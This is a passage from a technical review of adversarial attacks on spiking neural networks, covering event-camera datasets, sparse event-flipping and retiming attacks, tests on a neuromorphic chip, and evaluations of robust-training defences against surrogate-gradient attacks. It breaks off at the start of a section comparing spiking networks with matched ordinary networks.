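In the attacks described so far, the attacker altered an image before it was converted to spikes. An event camera, or dynamic vision sensor (DVS), produces spikes directly. Each pixel independently sends an event when the brightness at its position changes, recording the time, the position and the polarity (whether the brightness rose or fell). The camera sends nothing while the scene is still, and it has microsecond time resolution, as Büchel, Lenz and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Spiking Convolutional Neural Networks for Event-based Vision* (2021).

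Most attack studies use the same few datasets. For N-MNIST, a moving camera recorded each MNIST digit for 300 milliseconds. CIFAR10-DVS contains event recordings of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. DVS Gesture shows people making 11 kinds of hand and arm gestures. Some of these are clockwise and counterclockwise versions of the same movement, so a network needs the order of events to tell them apart.

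Researchers usually divide a recording into time bins and turn each bin into a frame with one channel per polarity. An integer frame holds the number of events at each position, while a binary frame records only whether there were any. Most neuromorphic processors accept only binary input, according to *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* by Lun and colleagues.

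### Why a pixel budget does not fit

The usual budget of 8/255 is meaningless for a binary frame, because each position holds 0 or 1 and rounding the altered frame back to those values restores the original. The smallest valid change is 1, so a limit below 1 on the change at any position rules out every alteration, and a limit of 1 lets the attacker write any recording.

Attackers therefore limit the number of changed positions, known as the L0 norm. Adding or deleting an event in a binary frame changes one position, and moving an event to an empty bin changes two. A CIFAR10-DVS recording in 10 frames has 10 × 2 × 128 × 128 = 327,680 positions, so 800 changes affect 0.24% of them, compared with 3.5% of the 23,120 positions in an N-MNIST recording. Because most positions are empty, the changes are a larger share of the events than of the positions. If events filled 5% of the CIFAR10-DVS positions,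 800 changes would be equivalent to about 5% of the events.

### Turning a gradient into spikes

The gradient at the input is a fraction for each position and time bin, and an attacker can't add fractions to a binary recording. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient*, solved this with a gradient-to-spike converter, which works in three steps:

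1. It scales the absolute gradients to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps each one with that probability, so large gradients usually survive and small ones rarely do.
2. It replaces the survivors with their signs, +1 or −1.
3. It cancels any change that is impossible, such as adding an event where there already is one or deleting one where there is none.

Suppose four positions have gradients of 0.8, −0.4, 0.2 and −0.1. Dividing their absolute values by the largest gives them probabilities of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 of being kept. If sampling keeps only the first two, the attack adds an event at the first position if it is empty and deletes any event at the second. It then recomputes the gradient on the altered recording and repeats, for at most 25 iterations. On N-MNIST, sampling removed more than 96% of the nonzero entries.

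Sometimes the gradient is zero everywhere, so the converter has nothing to convert. In networks trained with a mean-squared-error loss, this happened at the first iteration for 130 of 500 N-MNIST recordings and 41 of 500 CIFAR10-DVS recordings. For these cases, Liang and colleagues built a restricted spike flipper, which flips each position with the same small probability γ. After these random changes, the gradient may no longer be zero. The remedy is crude, since one use at their recommended γ of 0.05 changes about 1,730 of the 34,680 positions in their N-MNIST recordings.

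The zero gradients came at least partly from the attacker's surrogate, a rectangle that passed a gradient only to neurons within 0.25 of their threshold. Büchel and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing a different surrogate. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2025), in *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks*, also report no extreme vanishing of gradients with the training framework they used.

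The attack failed in a second way on networks trained with cross-entropy loss. On N-MNIST, it forced a chosen wrong label in 99.44% of attempts against a network trained with mean squared error, but in only 16.78% against one trained with cross-entropy, which could have made cross-entropy training look like a defence. Liang and colleagues found that the second-to-last layer of the cross-entropy network fired more and more during the attack, until the output stopped responding to any change. They raised that layer's firing threshold while computing the adversarial example, then tested the example on the unmodified network. For attacks that aim at any wrong label, this brought the success rate close to 100% on all four datasets they tested.

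Liang and colleagues concluded that spiking networks are more robust than ordinary ones, but they compared the two on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images converted to random spikes, not on event recordings. Attacks succeeded at high rates on both but needed larger perturbations on the spiking networks. Adversarial images crafted on ordinary networks fooled spiking ones less than 12% of the time. However, the attacker had exact gradients for the ordinary networks, and only a narrow surrogate gradient and one random draw of spikes per iteration for the spiking ones. A less efficient attack also needs larger perturbations, so the gap may be partly due to the weaker attack.

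### Checking each flip before making it

Even a good gradient is of limited use here, because it describes the effect of a tiny change and the attacker must make a large one. Büchel and colleagues adapted SparseFool, an attack for ordinary images that treats the boundary between classes as locally flat, finds the nearest point on it and concentrates the change in a few positions. Close to the boundary, the calculated change became too small to make any neuron fire differently, so the attack succeeded on only 12.9% of 100 N-MNIST recordings. Their modified version, SpikeFool, sets a minimum size for each step and rounds the result to whole events. Raptis and Stratigopoulos list its success rate on N-MNIST as at least 99.5%.

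The sparse dynamic attack of Lun and colleagues uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. Its loss is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, or 0 once another class has caught up. At each iteration the attack keeps the positions where the gradient predicts that a flip would lower this loss. It shortlists the 10 with the largest gradients at the first iteration, 20 at the second, and so on. It then flips each shortlisted position on its own, runs the network forward and records the finite difference

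FD_i = (L(x with position i flipped) − L(x)) / Δ_i

where Δ_i is +1 for an added event and −1 for a deleted one. Suppose the loss is 2.0, and flipping position A gives 1.6 while flipping position B gives 2.1. The attack flips A and drops B, although the gradient favoured both. It makes all the useful flips together and repeats until the network gives a wrong answer.

Flips that help separately may be redundant together, so the attack finishes by undoing some of them. It sorts the flips by their finite differences, then uses a binary search to find how many of the weakest it can undo while the network still misclassifies the input. The attack's forward runs require a lot of computation. On CIFAR10-DVS, the attack took about 12 iterations on average, and running 12 iterations involves testing 780 flips.

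Lun and colleagues compared attacks on undefended networks, using 100 correctly classified recordings per dataset, each represented as 10 binary frames. The table shows the percentage of recordings on which each attack succeeded with fewer than 200 or 800 changes, using the best of the four gradient methods they tried, and with no limit on changes. The median covers only successful attacks with no limit on changes.

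| Dataset | Attack | Under 200 | Under 800 | No limit | Median changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | Gradient-to-spike | 0 | 34 | 91 | 1,162 |
| N-MNIST | SpikeFool | 15 | 93 | 97 | 356 |
| N-MNIST | Sparse dynamic | 63 | 99 | 100 | 171 |
| DVS Gesture | Gradient-to-spike | 0 | 2 | 100 | 7,587 |
| DVS Gesture | SpikeFool | 3 | 16 | 69 | 1,908 |
| DVS Gesture | Sparse dynamic | 21 | 52 | 100 | 770 |
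| CIFAR10-DVS | Gradient-to-spike | 0 | 4 | 100 | 2,191 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | SpikeFool | 19 | 70 | 100 | 491 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Sparse dynamic | 38 | 82 | 100 | 303 |

On CIFAR10-DVS, the sparse dynamic attack fooled the network on 82% of recordings while changing fewer than 800 positions, the 0.24% calculated above. With 100 recordings, the margin of error on the 82% is about 7 or 8 points either way. A simpler version of the attack, which flipped the positions with the largest gradients, reached 69%. The better loss, the finite differences, the final reduction and the potential-dependent surrogate each added 3 or 4 points, and together they lowered the median from 450 changes to 303.

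The number of frames matters more than any of these refinements. With 5 frames, the attack succeeded on every CIFAR10-DVS recording within 800 changes. With 20 frames, it succeeded on 13% within that limit and on 89% with no limit. The limit is stricter at 20 frames because 800 changes cover only 0.12% of the positions, compared with 0.49% at 5 frames. The 11 failures with no limit are a warning sign that the attack is weak, so part of the apparent robustness at 20 frames comes from the weakness of the attack.

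### Small changes to every frame

Other studies apply the same 8/255 budget to integer frames, as if the event counts were pixel values. If the frames hold raw counts, 8/255 is about 0.03 of an event. Even if the researchers rescale the counts, the budget covers one whole event only where the full range stands for at least 32 events. The altered frames are valid inputs for a simulated network, but in general no camera could have recorded them.

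Wang and colleagues ran such attacks for 100 iterations on CIFAR10-DVS, against nine-layer VGG networks with 8 time steps and four kinds of robust training. The table below gives robust accuracy in per cent, converted from the published success rates. The last column shows results for their adaptive surrogate (ASSG) with their own optimiser.

| Training | Clean | HART, APGD | STBP, APGD | ASSG, SA-PGD |
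|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 79.7 | 64.6 | 63.9 | 50.9 |
| RAT | 82.5 | 66.0 | 64.8 | 55.4 |
| Sparse gradients | 79.4 | 65.5 | 63.7 | 56.4 |
| TRADES | 76.6 | 66.0 | 65.8 | 63.2 |

On the first network, the published attack success rate rose from 36.1% with STBP to 49.1% with ASSG. Both figures include the 20.3% of recordings that the network misclassified without any attack. Among the recordings it had classified correctly, the attack caused errors on about a fifth with STBP and just over a third with ASSG.

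These figures aren't directly comparable with the 82% of the sparse dynamic attack. That attack flips a few values in binary frames, against a network with no defence, and its success rate covers only recordings that the network had classified correctly. Wang and colleagues allow a tiny change at every position, against networks trained to resist such changes. Neither attack is simply stronger, because the sparse attack must leave more than 99% of the positions unchanged, while the attack Wang and colleagues use can't add even one whole event under the usual scaling.

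The 8/255 budget also seems mild for event frames. Lun and colleagues attacked an undefended network on integer CIFAR10-DVS frames with PGD at 8/255, and their best gradient succeeded on 45.94% of the correctly classified recordings, leaving 42.6% robust accuracy. The same kind of attack left undefended networks with almost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs. A longer attack would probably lower the 42.6% figure, but much of the difference may come from the data, since a tiny change in an event count means less than a tiny change in brightness.

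### One pattern for many recordings

An attack that computes a new perturbation for each recording is hard to carry out in practice, because the attacker would have to intercept the events, run the attack and replace the recording in real time. Raptis and Stratigopoulos therefore developed an attack that reuses a single pattern of events across recordings, in addition to one for individual recordings.

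The individual attack gives each position a probability and flips those above 0.5. It uses a straight-through estimate for this cut-off in the backward pass. Its loss rewards few changes, fewer spikes from the output neuron of the original class, and a clear margin for the new class. The attack succeeded on every correctly classified recording in N-MNIST, DVS Gesture and a dataset of spoken digits that an artificial ear had turned into spikes on 700 channels. Average generation time ranged from 2.3 seconds for N-MNIST to 9.8 seconds for speech.

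Raptis and Stratigopoulos claim to beat all earlier gradient attacks on every metric, including the size of the perturbation. On N-MNIST, their attack changed 0.0305% of positions on average, compared with 0.1845% for SpikeFool. But their percentage is based on a grid of 300 time steps and SpikeFool's on a grid of 60, so the attacks changed about 212 and 256 positions respectively. On the gesture data, their attack changed about 855 positions and SpikeFool about 309 in the setting that always succeeded. Büchel and colleagues cut these recordings into 200-millisecond slices for SpikeFool, while Raptis and Stratigopoulos used 1.45 seconds. The percentages therefore don't show which attack needs fewer changes.

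The universal attack runs the whole dataset through the network and adds up the gradients at the first layer. Positions with consistently large gradients become events in a fixed pattern, which the attacker adds to any input. The pattern fooled the network on 87.66% of gesture recordings and 78.35% of spoken digits. For the gestures, it has about 37,500 events, 44 times as many changes as a perturbation made for a single recording.

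The tests included training data, since they covered 1,304 of the 1,341 gesture recordings. The researchers also built the pattern from the same recordings they tested it on, so it might succeed less often on new ones. Büchel and colleagues had earlier built a universal patch for gestures that succeeded 77% of the time. But their patch had to force one chosen label, which is harder than causing any error, so the ten-point difference is weak evidence of which method is better.

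### Moving events without adding any

An attacker who adds events raises the event count, which a monitor could notice. Yu and colleagues keep every event and change only its time. An event must stay at its pixel and polarity, remain within the recording, and land in a bin that no other event at that pixel and polarity occupies. If a pixel has events in bins 2, 3 and 7, the first can move to bin 1, but it can move to bin 3 only if the event there moves away. With δ as the number of bins that an event moves, the attacker faces one of three limits:

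- the largest |δ| of any event, which corresponds to timing noise in a sensor;
- the sum of |δ| over all events, which is the total delay;
- the number of events with δ ≠ 0.

The attack learns a probability for every possible shift of every event. The backward pass uses a blurred recording, with each event spread over its possible bins according to these probabilities. The forward pass uses a real schedule that obeys the rules and the limit, so the attack always measures its loss on a valid recording. On DVS Gesture, it succeeded more than 90% of the time while moving fewer than 2% of the events. The 2% is a share of events, so it is not comparable with the 0.24% of positions above. Integer frames were harder to attack than binary ones.

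Random shuffling barely hurt the networks of Bu and colleagues. The retiming results suggest that a few well-chosen shifts can do far more damage, at least on gesture data, where timing carries information.

Yu and colleagues argue that such timing shifts are realistic because event cameras have timing noise and delays. How realistic they are depends on the width of the bins. With the 5-millisecond bins that Liang and colleagues used for N-MNIST, a shift of a few microseconds can move an event near the edge of a bin into the next one, but an event in the middle has to shift by 2.5 milliseconds.

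### From simulation to a chip

Liang and colleagues left attacks on physical devices to future work. Büchel and colleagues then ran what they describe as the first test of adversarial examples on neuromorphic hardware. They used Speck2b, a prototype chip with 327,000 spiking neurons made by SynSense, and computed the attacks on a simulated copy of the network.

Each neuron on the chip updates whenever an event reaches it, rather than in time steps, so the researchers had to turn the attacked frames back into a list of timed events. They compared the original and attacked frames to find the new events, then inserted these into the original list. They ignored deletions, which were rare. On N-MNIST, the attack added 28 events for each one it removed.

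Unlike the simulation, the chip also stores weights with only 8 bits, handles events one after another, and buffers them when many arrive at once, which can change their order and therefore which neurons fire later. For the gestures, the researchers used 100 frames per slice instead of 20 to follow the timing more closely. They report that the perturbations also worked on the chip, so the simulation used to design an attack does not need to match the hardware exactly. Changes in event order would probably matter more to an attack that relies on exact timing.

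Speck2b has a built-in event camera, but in these experiments the events came from the datasets through a separate control chip. An attacker doing the same would need access to the data between the camera and the network. A physical attack would have to make a real camera produce the extra events, for example with a moving or flickering object in the scene. Büchel and colleagues' gesture patches are a step toward such an attack, since they don't depend on the particular recording and concentrate the added events in one area.

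## Does training for robustness hold up against the stronger attacks?

Most of the networks attacked so far had no defence, and multi-step attacks at 8/255 left them with almost no accuracy. Nearly every defence for spiking networks builds on adversarial training, which looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

where δ is the perturbation, y the correct label and f the network with weights θ. The inner maximum is what an attacker looks for, so the trainer runs an attack on each training image. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images.

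Training for robustness takes more computation in a spiking network. With a ten-step attack, one weight update takes 11 forward and backward passes. A spiking network with 8 time steps runs each pass through 8 linked copies of itself, so the update takes the equivalent of 88 passes. Researchers therefore often train with only one or two attack steps and a perturbation budget of 2/255, then test at 8/255. The training attack also depends on a surrogate gradient, so it can be as misleading as any other attack that uses one.

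### Crafted noise, tame weights and sparse gradients

HIRE-SNN, the method of Kundu and colleagues, gets its attacked images almost for free. It starts from a normally trained network that it has converted to spikes, and divides the time steps into equal periods. After each period, one backward pass gives the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels. The first updates the network, and the second updates the noise κ that the method adds to the image in the next period:

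κ ← clip(κ + ε_s·sign(∇L(x)), −ε_t, ε_t)

Here ε_s is the size of one step and ε_t is the limit on the noise. The network trains on several perturbed versions of each image without extra training time. However, with the two periods that Xu and colleagues used, the noise changes only twice per run, and each change relies on a gradient from half the time steps.

SNN-RAT, by Ding and colleagues, combines single-step adversarial training with a penalty on the weights. The penalty is meant to limit the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. If each of ten layers can stretch a perturbation by a factor of 1.2, the network can stretch it about sixfold. The penalty pushes each weight matrix toward being orthogonal, which means that it preserves the length of every vector and so doesn't stretch the perturbation. But the penalty acts on the weighted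 sums that enter the neurons, and a neuron just below its threshold can still turn a tiny change in its sum into a whole spike.

The third approach, from a 2024 paper by Liu, Bu and colleagues, penalises dense gradients at the pixels. The reasoning, which Luu and Luu also applied to phase-coded networks, is that a sign attack has less advantage over random noise when fewer pixels have a nonzero gradient. Of the four training methods tested against ASSG on CIFAR-10, this one was the most robust.

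### Starting from a robust ordinary network

Özdenizci and Legenstein avoid most of the computation by training an ordinary, non-spiking network on ten-step PGD images and then converting it to a spiking one. This also lets them train with exact gradients. To set the firing thresholds, they run 640 training images through the network for 100 time steps. Layer by layer, they set the threshold near the top of the range of inputs that the neurons receive, then lower it, to 30% of that value for CIFAR-10, so that the neurons fire more often.

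They also keep part of the ordinary network's batch normalisation, which standardises a layer's inputs and then applies a learned scale and shift. The spiking network reuses the scale and shift but re-estimates the means and variances across its time steps.

Straight after conversion, a network with 8 time steps is no better than chance. Özdenizci and Legenstein therefore fine-tune the weights and thresholds for 60 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images, with the loss

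L(f(x), y) + β·KL(f(x̃) ‖ f(x))

The KL term measures how far the class probabilities for the attacked image x̃ differ from those for the clean image x, and β sets the term's weight. The attacked image comes from a single gradient step at 2/255.

They varied the starting weights and the fine-tuning of a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 to find out which stage provides the robustness. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, with the ensemble of 19 gradient methods described earlier.

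| Starting weights | Spiking stage | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (spiking network from scratch) | Adversarial | 91.75 | 6.70 |
| Normally trained ordinary network | Adversarial | 93.53 | 0.74 |
| Adversarially trained ordinary network | Normal | 92.18 | 10.03 |
| Adversarially trained ordinary network | Adversarial | 92.14 | 13.18 |

Most of the robustness came from the ordinary network. Adversarial fine-tuning added only about three points and could not make up for starting with normally trained weights. Özdenizci and Legenstein consider the second row the closest parallel to HIRE-SNN. The method can also start from a better ordinary network. When they trained that network with the TRADES loss, the converted one kept 19.65% accuracy under attack. Training it at 8/255 and raising β to 6 increased this to 26.90%.

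Schmolli and colleagues extended the method to networks with few connections, which need less memory. They gave every connection in a robust ordinary network a score, adjusted the scores using attacked images while keeping the weights fixed, and removed the connections with the lowest scores. Then they converted the remaining network to a spiking one and fine-tuned it.

A VGG-16 with 90% of its connections removed kept 26.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 against a ten-step PGD ensemble. A network with the same pattern of connections, but trained with spikes from scratch, kept only 9.7%, slightly less than one with a random pattern (11.9%). The robustness therefore came from the weights that the ordinary network had learned, not from the pattern of its connections. A version that removed 99% of the connections, in different proportions from different layers, still kept 22.9% robust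 accuracy and 85.2% clean accuracy. Changing the attack reduced robust accuracy more than pruning did, as an ensemble with APGD lowered the 26.1% to 21.1%.

### Four kinds of training under eight surrogates

Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison of surrogates on networks with four kinds of robust training. Two were designed for spiking networks, HIRE-SNN and temporal information concentration (TIC). The other two came from work on ordinary networks:

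- Friendly adversarial training (FAT) stops the training attack soon after the network misclassifies an image, so that the attacked images are not too hard to learn from.
- Diffusion-augmented training adds images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and uses the TRADES loss. For CIFAR-10 the generator supplied 10 million images, 200 times the size of the original training set.

TIC keeps the training loss at every time step close to a small constant α:

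L = (1/T)·Σ |L_t − α|

TIC is meant to keep the network from concentrating its information in the early time steps as training progresses. Xu and colleagues list it as adversarial training, but its loss uses no attacked images. The constraint is also weak. They set α to 0.001 for CIFAR-10, a loss that corresponds to 99.9% confidence in the correct class, so TIC hardly differs from ordinary training until the network nears that confidence.

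They attacked each network with 40 steps of APGD at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), on 1,000 images it had classified correctly. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The last two columns convert the attack success rates into approximate robust accuracy.

| Training | Clean | Success, worst surrogate | Success, best surrogate | Robust accuracy, worst surrogate | Robust accuracy, best surrogate |
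|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRE-SNN | 89.0 | 31.3 | 98.5 | 61 | 1 |
| TIC | 92.3 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| FAT | 73.2 | 54.6 | 73.2 | 33 | 20 |
| Diffusion-augmented | 66.8 | 34.1 | 56.0 | 44 | 29 |

With the worst surrogate, HIRE-SNN ranks first, 17 points ahead of the diffusion-augmented network. With the best surrogate, HIRE-SNN has almost no accuracy left and the diffusion-augmented network ranks first. TIC fails against every surrogate, so anyone who ran a multi-step attack would have seen its weakness.

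The surrogate gradient named after HIRE-SNN's training procedure gave the strongest attack on the CIFAR-10 network. On CIFAR-100, it succeeded on only 68.0% of images, while the triangular surrogate succeeded on 95.9%. Testing with the training surrogate alone would have been accurate on CIFAR-10 but would have made about a third of the CIFAR-100 images look safe.

Attack success depended less on the surrogate for the two networks trained with methods from ordinary networks. Attacks on the diffusion-augmented network succeeded on 54.4% to 56.0% of images with five of the seven surrogates. The optimiser made a bigger difference. With the arctangent surrogate and the same 40 steps, PGD succeeded on 38.0% of images and APGD on 55.4%. The gap between PGD and APGD was 25 percentage points against FAT.

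Diffusion-augmented training held up best, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 25 points below the TIC network's. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is 41.0%, and it keeps about 15% robust accuracy under the strongest surrogate. FAT has nearly the same clean accuracy there (40.8%) but keeps only about 4% robust accuracy. These robust accuracies are upper bounds, because each attack used one surrogate throughout and nobody combined the successes of different surrogates.

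### SNN-RAT and the converted network attacked again

The appendix to Özdenizci and Legenstein's paper gives results for a one-step FGSM attack at 8/255 with each surrogate, for SNN-RAT and for their own networks. The table shows accuracy in per cent for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. The two converted networks started as ordinary networks, one trained with standard adversarial training and the other with TRADES.

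| Gradient used in the attack | SNN-RAT | Converted, standard | Converted, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, width 1 (used in training) | 45.01 | 53.61 | 71.50 |
| Triangle, width 0.5 | 82.20 | 39.25 | 52.09 |
| Triangle, width 2 | 39.27 | 74.36 | 82.94 |
| Best single exponential against SNN-RAT | 36.91 | 69.65 | 79.66 |
| Backward pass through rate | 51.46 | 41.33 | 46.68 |
| All 19 methods combined | 32.80 | 33.94 | 41.42 |

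When the attack used the training surrogate, the converted network with standard training was 8.6 points ahead of SNN-RAT. Against the full ensemble, its lead shrank to 1.1 points. The converted networks lost more of their apparent robustness than SNN-RAT did, so the test was harsher on the authors' own method than on its competitor.

The best width for the triangular surrogate differs between the two networks. A triangle of width 0.5 is the strongest single attack on the converted network with standard training but is nearly useless against SNN-RAT, while a triangle of width 2 does well against SNN-RAT and badly against the converted network. A likely reason is that the potentials differ in scale. SNN-RAT fixes its thresholds at 1, while the converted network learns its own, starting from values scaled down to 30%. A triangle that extends 1 on either side may be far too wide for a neuron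 with a much lower threshold. An attacker who scaled the surrogate to each layer's threshold might need fewer attempts.

The gap is larger under multi-step attacks. The converted TRADES network kept 62.03% accuracy under 20-step PGD with the training surrogate, but 19.65% under the ensemble. The converted network with standard training kept 37.42% and 13.18%. The overestimate was smaller on CIFAR-100, where accuracy with standard training fell from 12.56% to 7.64%.

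Attacks based on firing rates would not have fully exposed this. Under RGA with 20 steps, SNN-RAT kept 17.98% accuracy, more than the 16.44% of the converted network with standard training. Under the ensemble, SNN-RAT kept only 10.06%, less than the converted network's 13.18%.

The strongest attack in the study was an APGD ensemble that tried nine wrong classes in turn. Under this attack, SNN-RAT classified 7.69% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the converted network with standard training 9.19%, and the converted network with TRADES 16.11%. On CIFAR-100, all the networks scored between 4.7% and 6.5%. The converted networks kept an advantage under every strong attack on CIFAR-10, but at 8/255 even the best of them in this comparison misclassified about five images in six.

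### Learning from weak attacks

A poor gradient does more damage during training than during evaluation, because the network adapts to it. The training loss falls if the network learns to classify attacked images correctly, but it also falls if the weights shift so that the surrogate gradient no longer finds damaging images. The training objective doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, and only the first is robustness. Özdenizci and Legenstein conclude that adversarial training with surrogate gradients biases a spiking network towards the surrogate used in training and leaves it vulnerable to an attacker who uses a different one.

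Their results fit this account but don't prove it. A network that had learned to make its own surrogate misleading should look robust to attacks that use that surrogate and much less robust to attacks that use others, as the converted networks did. But the mismatch between the surrogate's width and the learned thresholds would produce the same pattern even if the network had learned no such thing. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical networks with attacks of different strengths, then attack them all with the same strong ensemble of attacks.

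The attacks used in training also take too few steps. SNN-RAT trains on one-step attacks, and the training runs for the ASSG results used five steps, yet attacks with ASSG were still improving after 100. Such short attacks stop well before they reach the perturbations that raise the loss most, so the network learns to resist weaker perturbations than a longer attack would find. More steps would help only if the gradient is good enough to make use of them. ASSG hardly adapts within ten steps, so it would add little to a short training attack.

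Özdenizci and Legenstein found that fine-tuning became unstable when they trained on spiking gradients with perturbations larger than 2/255. The defence also looks much better at 2/255, the size they did train on. Under the 20-step ensemble at that size, the converted networks kept 70% to 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 92% on clean images. The low scores at 8/255 therefore come from testing the networks on perturbations four times as large as any they were trained on.

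Training an ordinary network at 8/255 before conversion avoids the instability. Schmolli and colleagues did this for a VGG-16 with 90% of its connections removed. Robust accuracy under the ten-step ensemble at 8/255 rose from 26.1% to 40.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 89.5% to 83.2%. The 40.0% is one of the highest robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 for a directly encoded spiking network under an attack with many surrogates, though ten steps is a short attack.

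### Moving neurons away from the threshold

A group separate from the one behind ASSG aims at the neurons that an attacker can flip most easily. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, argue that neurons close to their threshold limit the robustness of a spiking network. Small changes flip them, and they carry the largest surrogate gradients. Threshold Guarding Optimization (TGO) therefore adds to the loss, for every neuron and time step, the penalty

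max(0, d − |V − V_th|)

where V is the potential, V_th the threshold and d the width of a protected margin. If d were 0.5, a neuron 0.1 from its threshold would pay 0.4, and one 0.5 away would pay nothing. The weight of the penalty starts at zero and grows during training, because a strong penalty at the outset prevents the network from learning. The method cut the number of neurons near the threshold by about 40%.

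A neuron far from its threshold needs a larger push to change its output, so a wide margin can protect the network. The argument about the surrogate gradient is weaker, because the surrogate is part of the attacker's calculation. If training moves neurons to where the surrogate is small, the attacker gets a weaker signal even if the network is no harder to fool, and a wider surrogate may recover that signal. The same caution applies to *MPD-SGR*, which uses the distribution of membrane potentials to regularise the surrogate gradient.

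For neurons that stay close to their thresholds, TGO adds random noise with a variance of 0.4 to the potential. Without noise, an attacker who pushes a neuron from 0.05 below its threshold to 0.05 above it always causes a spike. With noise, the same push raises the chance of a spike only from 47% to 53%. If the attacker pushes 100 such neurons, about six more fire on average, compared with random variation of about five, so the noise partly hides the attack's effect but doesn't remove it. Noise also gives the attacker a little influence over neurons far from their thresholds. Without noise, a push of 0.1 has no effect on whether a neuron 1.0 below its threshold fires, but with noise it raises the chance from 5.7% to 7.7%.

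The next table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, for a wide residual network with four time steps. All three versions trained on two-step PGD images at 2/255. For TGO, the APGD attack averaged its gradient over three random draws.

| Attack | Training | 7 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Adversarial only | 11.14 | 9.22 | 7.50 | 6.72 |
| PGD | With sparse gradients | 21.93 | 18.46 | 12.28 | 9.78 |
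| PGD | With TGO | 27.78 | 22.75 | 15.99 | 12.91 |
| APGD | Adversarial only | 9.34 | 6.85 | 4.34 | 3.62 |
| APGD | With sparse gradients | 14.48 | 12.78 | 8.83 | 7.20 |
| APGD | With TGO | 18.93 | 14.32 | 9.71 | 7.53 |

Under APGD, TGO's accuracy lead over sparse gradients shrinks from 4.5 points at 7 steps to 0.3 at 40, though both methods still kept about twice the accuracy of plain adversarial training. No method's accuracy had levelled off by 40 steps. Under PGD, DLIF, a 2024 defence by Ding and colleagues, was more accurate than TGO at 40 steps (13.30%), although it had been far behind at 7 (15.20%).

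An experiment that tested TGO's two parts, the penalty and the noise, separately casts doubt on the penalty. On a VGG-11 trained with RAT, the penalty alone raised accuracy under FGSM from 20.9% to 26.2%. Under 40 steps of PGD, it lowered accuracy from 6.9% to 6.2%, and it reduced clean accuracy by 6.4 points. A weakened gradient would produce a gain like this, which disappears when the attack has more steps. The noise alone raised accuracy under 40 steps of PGD to 9.1%, and the two parts together raised it to 9.3%.

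An attacker could also exploit the noise. With random noise, a neuron's probability of firing has a true derivative, which is a bell curve centred on the threshold with a standard deviation of about 0.63. An attacker could use that curve as the surrogate and average over many draws. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe no such attack, and three draws are few, given that networks with Poisson input still gave noisy gradients after ten.

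TGO also brought small gains on CIFAR10-DVS, the event-camera dataset. Accuracy under 50 steps of PGD rose from 44.2% to 46.2%, and the success rate of an attack that changes the events directly fell from 44.3% to 31.0%. But the network with TGO was slightly more accurate under 30 steps of PGD (48.8%) than under 10 (48.1%), a mild sign that PGD was not working well against it.

### What the newest defences have faced

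Özdenizci and Legenstein set a demanding standard with their ensemble of 19 gradient methods, and some later work has kept to it. Schmolli and colleagues used the ensemble throughout and added RGA on TinyImageNet. They report that the 2024 paper on sparse gradients also used an ensemble. Liu and colleagues' 2026 defence, a stochastic quantisation encoding, was tested against attacks using several surrogates and rate gradients.

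Other 2026 papers tested less thoroughly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe attacks on TGO that varied the optimiser, the number of steps and the target class, but none that varied the surrogate or worked with firing rates. The evaluation of the burst-firing neuron used at most ten steps of PGD, and that of the information-bottleneck method at most seven. None of these evaluations used ASSG. Its developers ran it only on networks they had trained themselves, so it has not yet been tested on the released SNN-RAT model, the converted networks or TGO.

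## Are spiking networks more robust than matched ordinary networks?

Most of the robust accuracies so far come from comparing spiking networks with one another. To test whether the spikes themselves add robustness, researchers must also attack an ordinary network that is otherwise as similar as possible. Sharmin and colleagues tried this in 2019 and 2020, but they used only a few attack steps and, for the spiking network, a single approximate gradient.

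### What a fair comparison needs

The two networks should have the same architecture and similar accuracy on clean images, because training can trade accuracy for robustness. Özdenizci and Legenstein trained an ordinary VGG-11 on attacked CIFAR-10 images with three perturbation budgets, then tested each version at 8/255 with AutoAttack, the four-attack ensemble of Croce and Hein. Training at 2/255 gave 93.55% clean accuracy and 16.64% robust accuracy, training at 4/255 gave 91.05% and 32.61%, and training at 8/255 gave 85.07% and 45.05%. Going from the smallest budget to the largest lowered clean accuracy by 8.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 28. A spiking network with 85% clean and 30% robust accuracy would be more robust than the version trained at 2/255, but about 15 points less robust than the version trained at 8/255, which has about the same clean accuracy.

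Each network should also face the strongest attack known for its type. For ordinary networks, that is AutoAttack or a similar attack with exact gradients. For spiking networks, it is an attack that uses many surrogate gradients or an adaptive one and runs for at least 100 iterations. Weak attacks are much more common in tests of spiking networks, so a finding that the spiking network is less robust is more trustworthy than a finding that it is more robust.

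Comparing the spiking network with a quantised ordinary network, which rounds every activation to a few levels, helps to explain any remaining difference in robustness. Over 8 time steps, a spiking neuron's firing rate can take only nine values. An ordinary network with nine activation levels passes on equally coarse values, but computes them in one pass, with no membrane potential, leak or reset. If it resists attacks as well as the spiking network does, the coarse values explain the resistance and the spiking dynamics add nothing. Rounding has no usable derivative either, so attacks on the quantised network need an approximate gradient, which can inflate its robustness score in the same way.

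### Leaky networks against a quantised one

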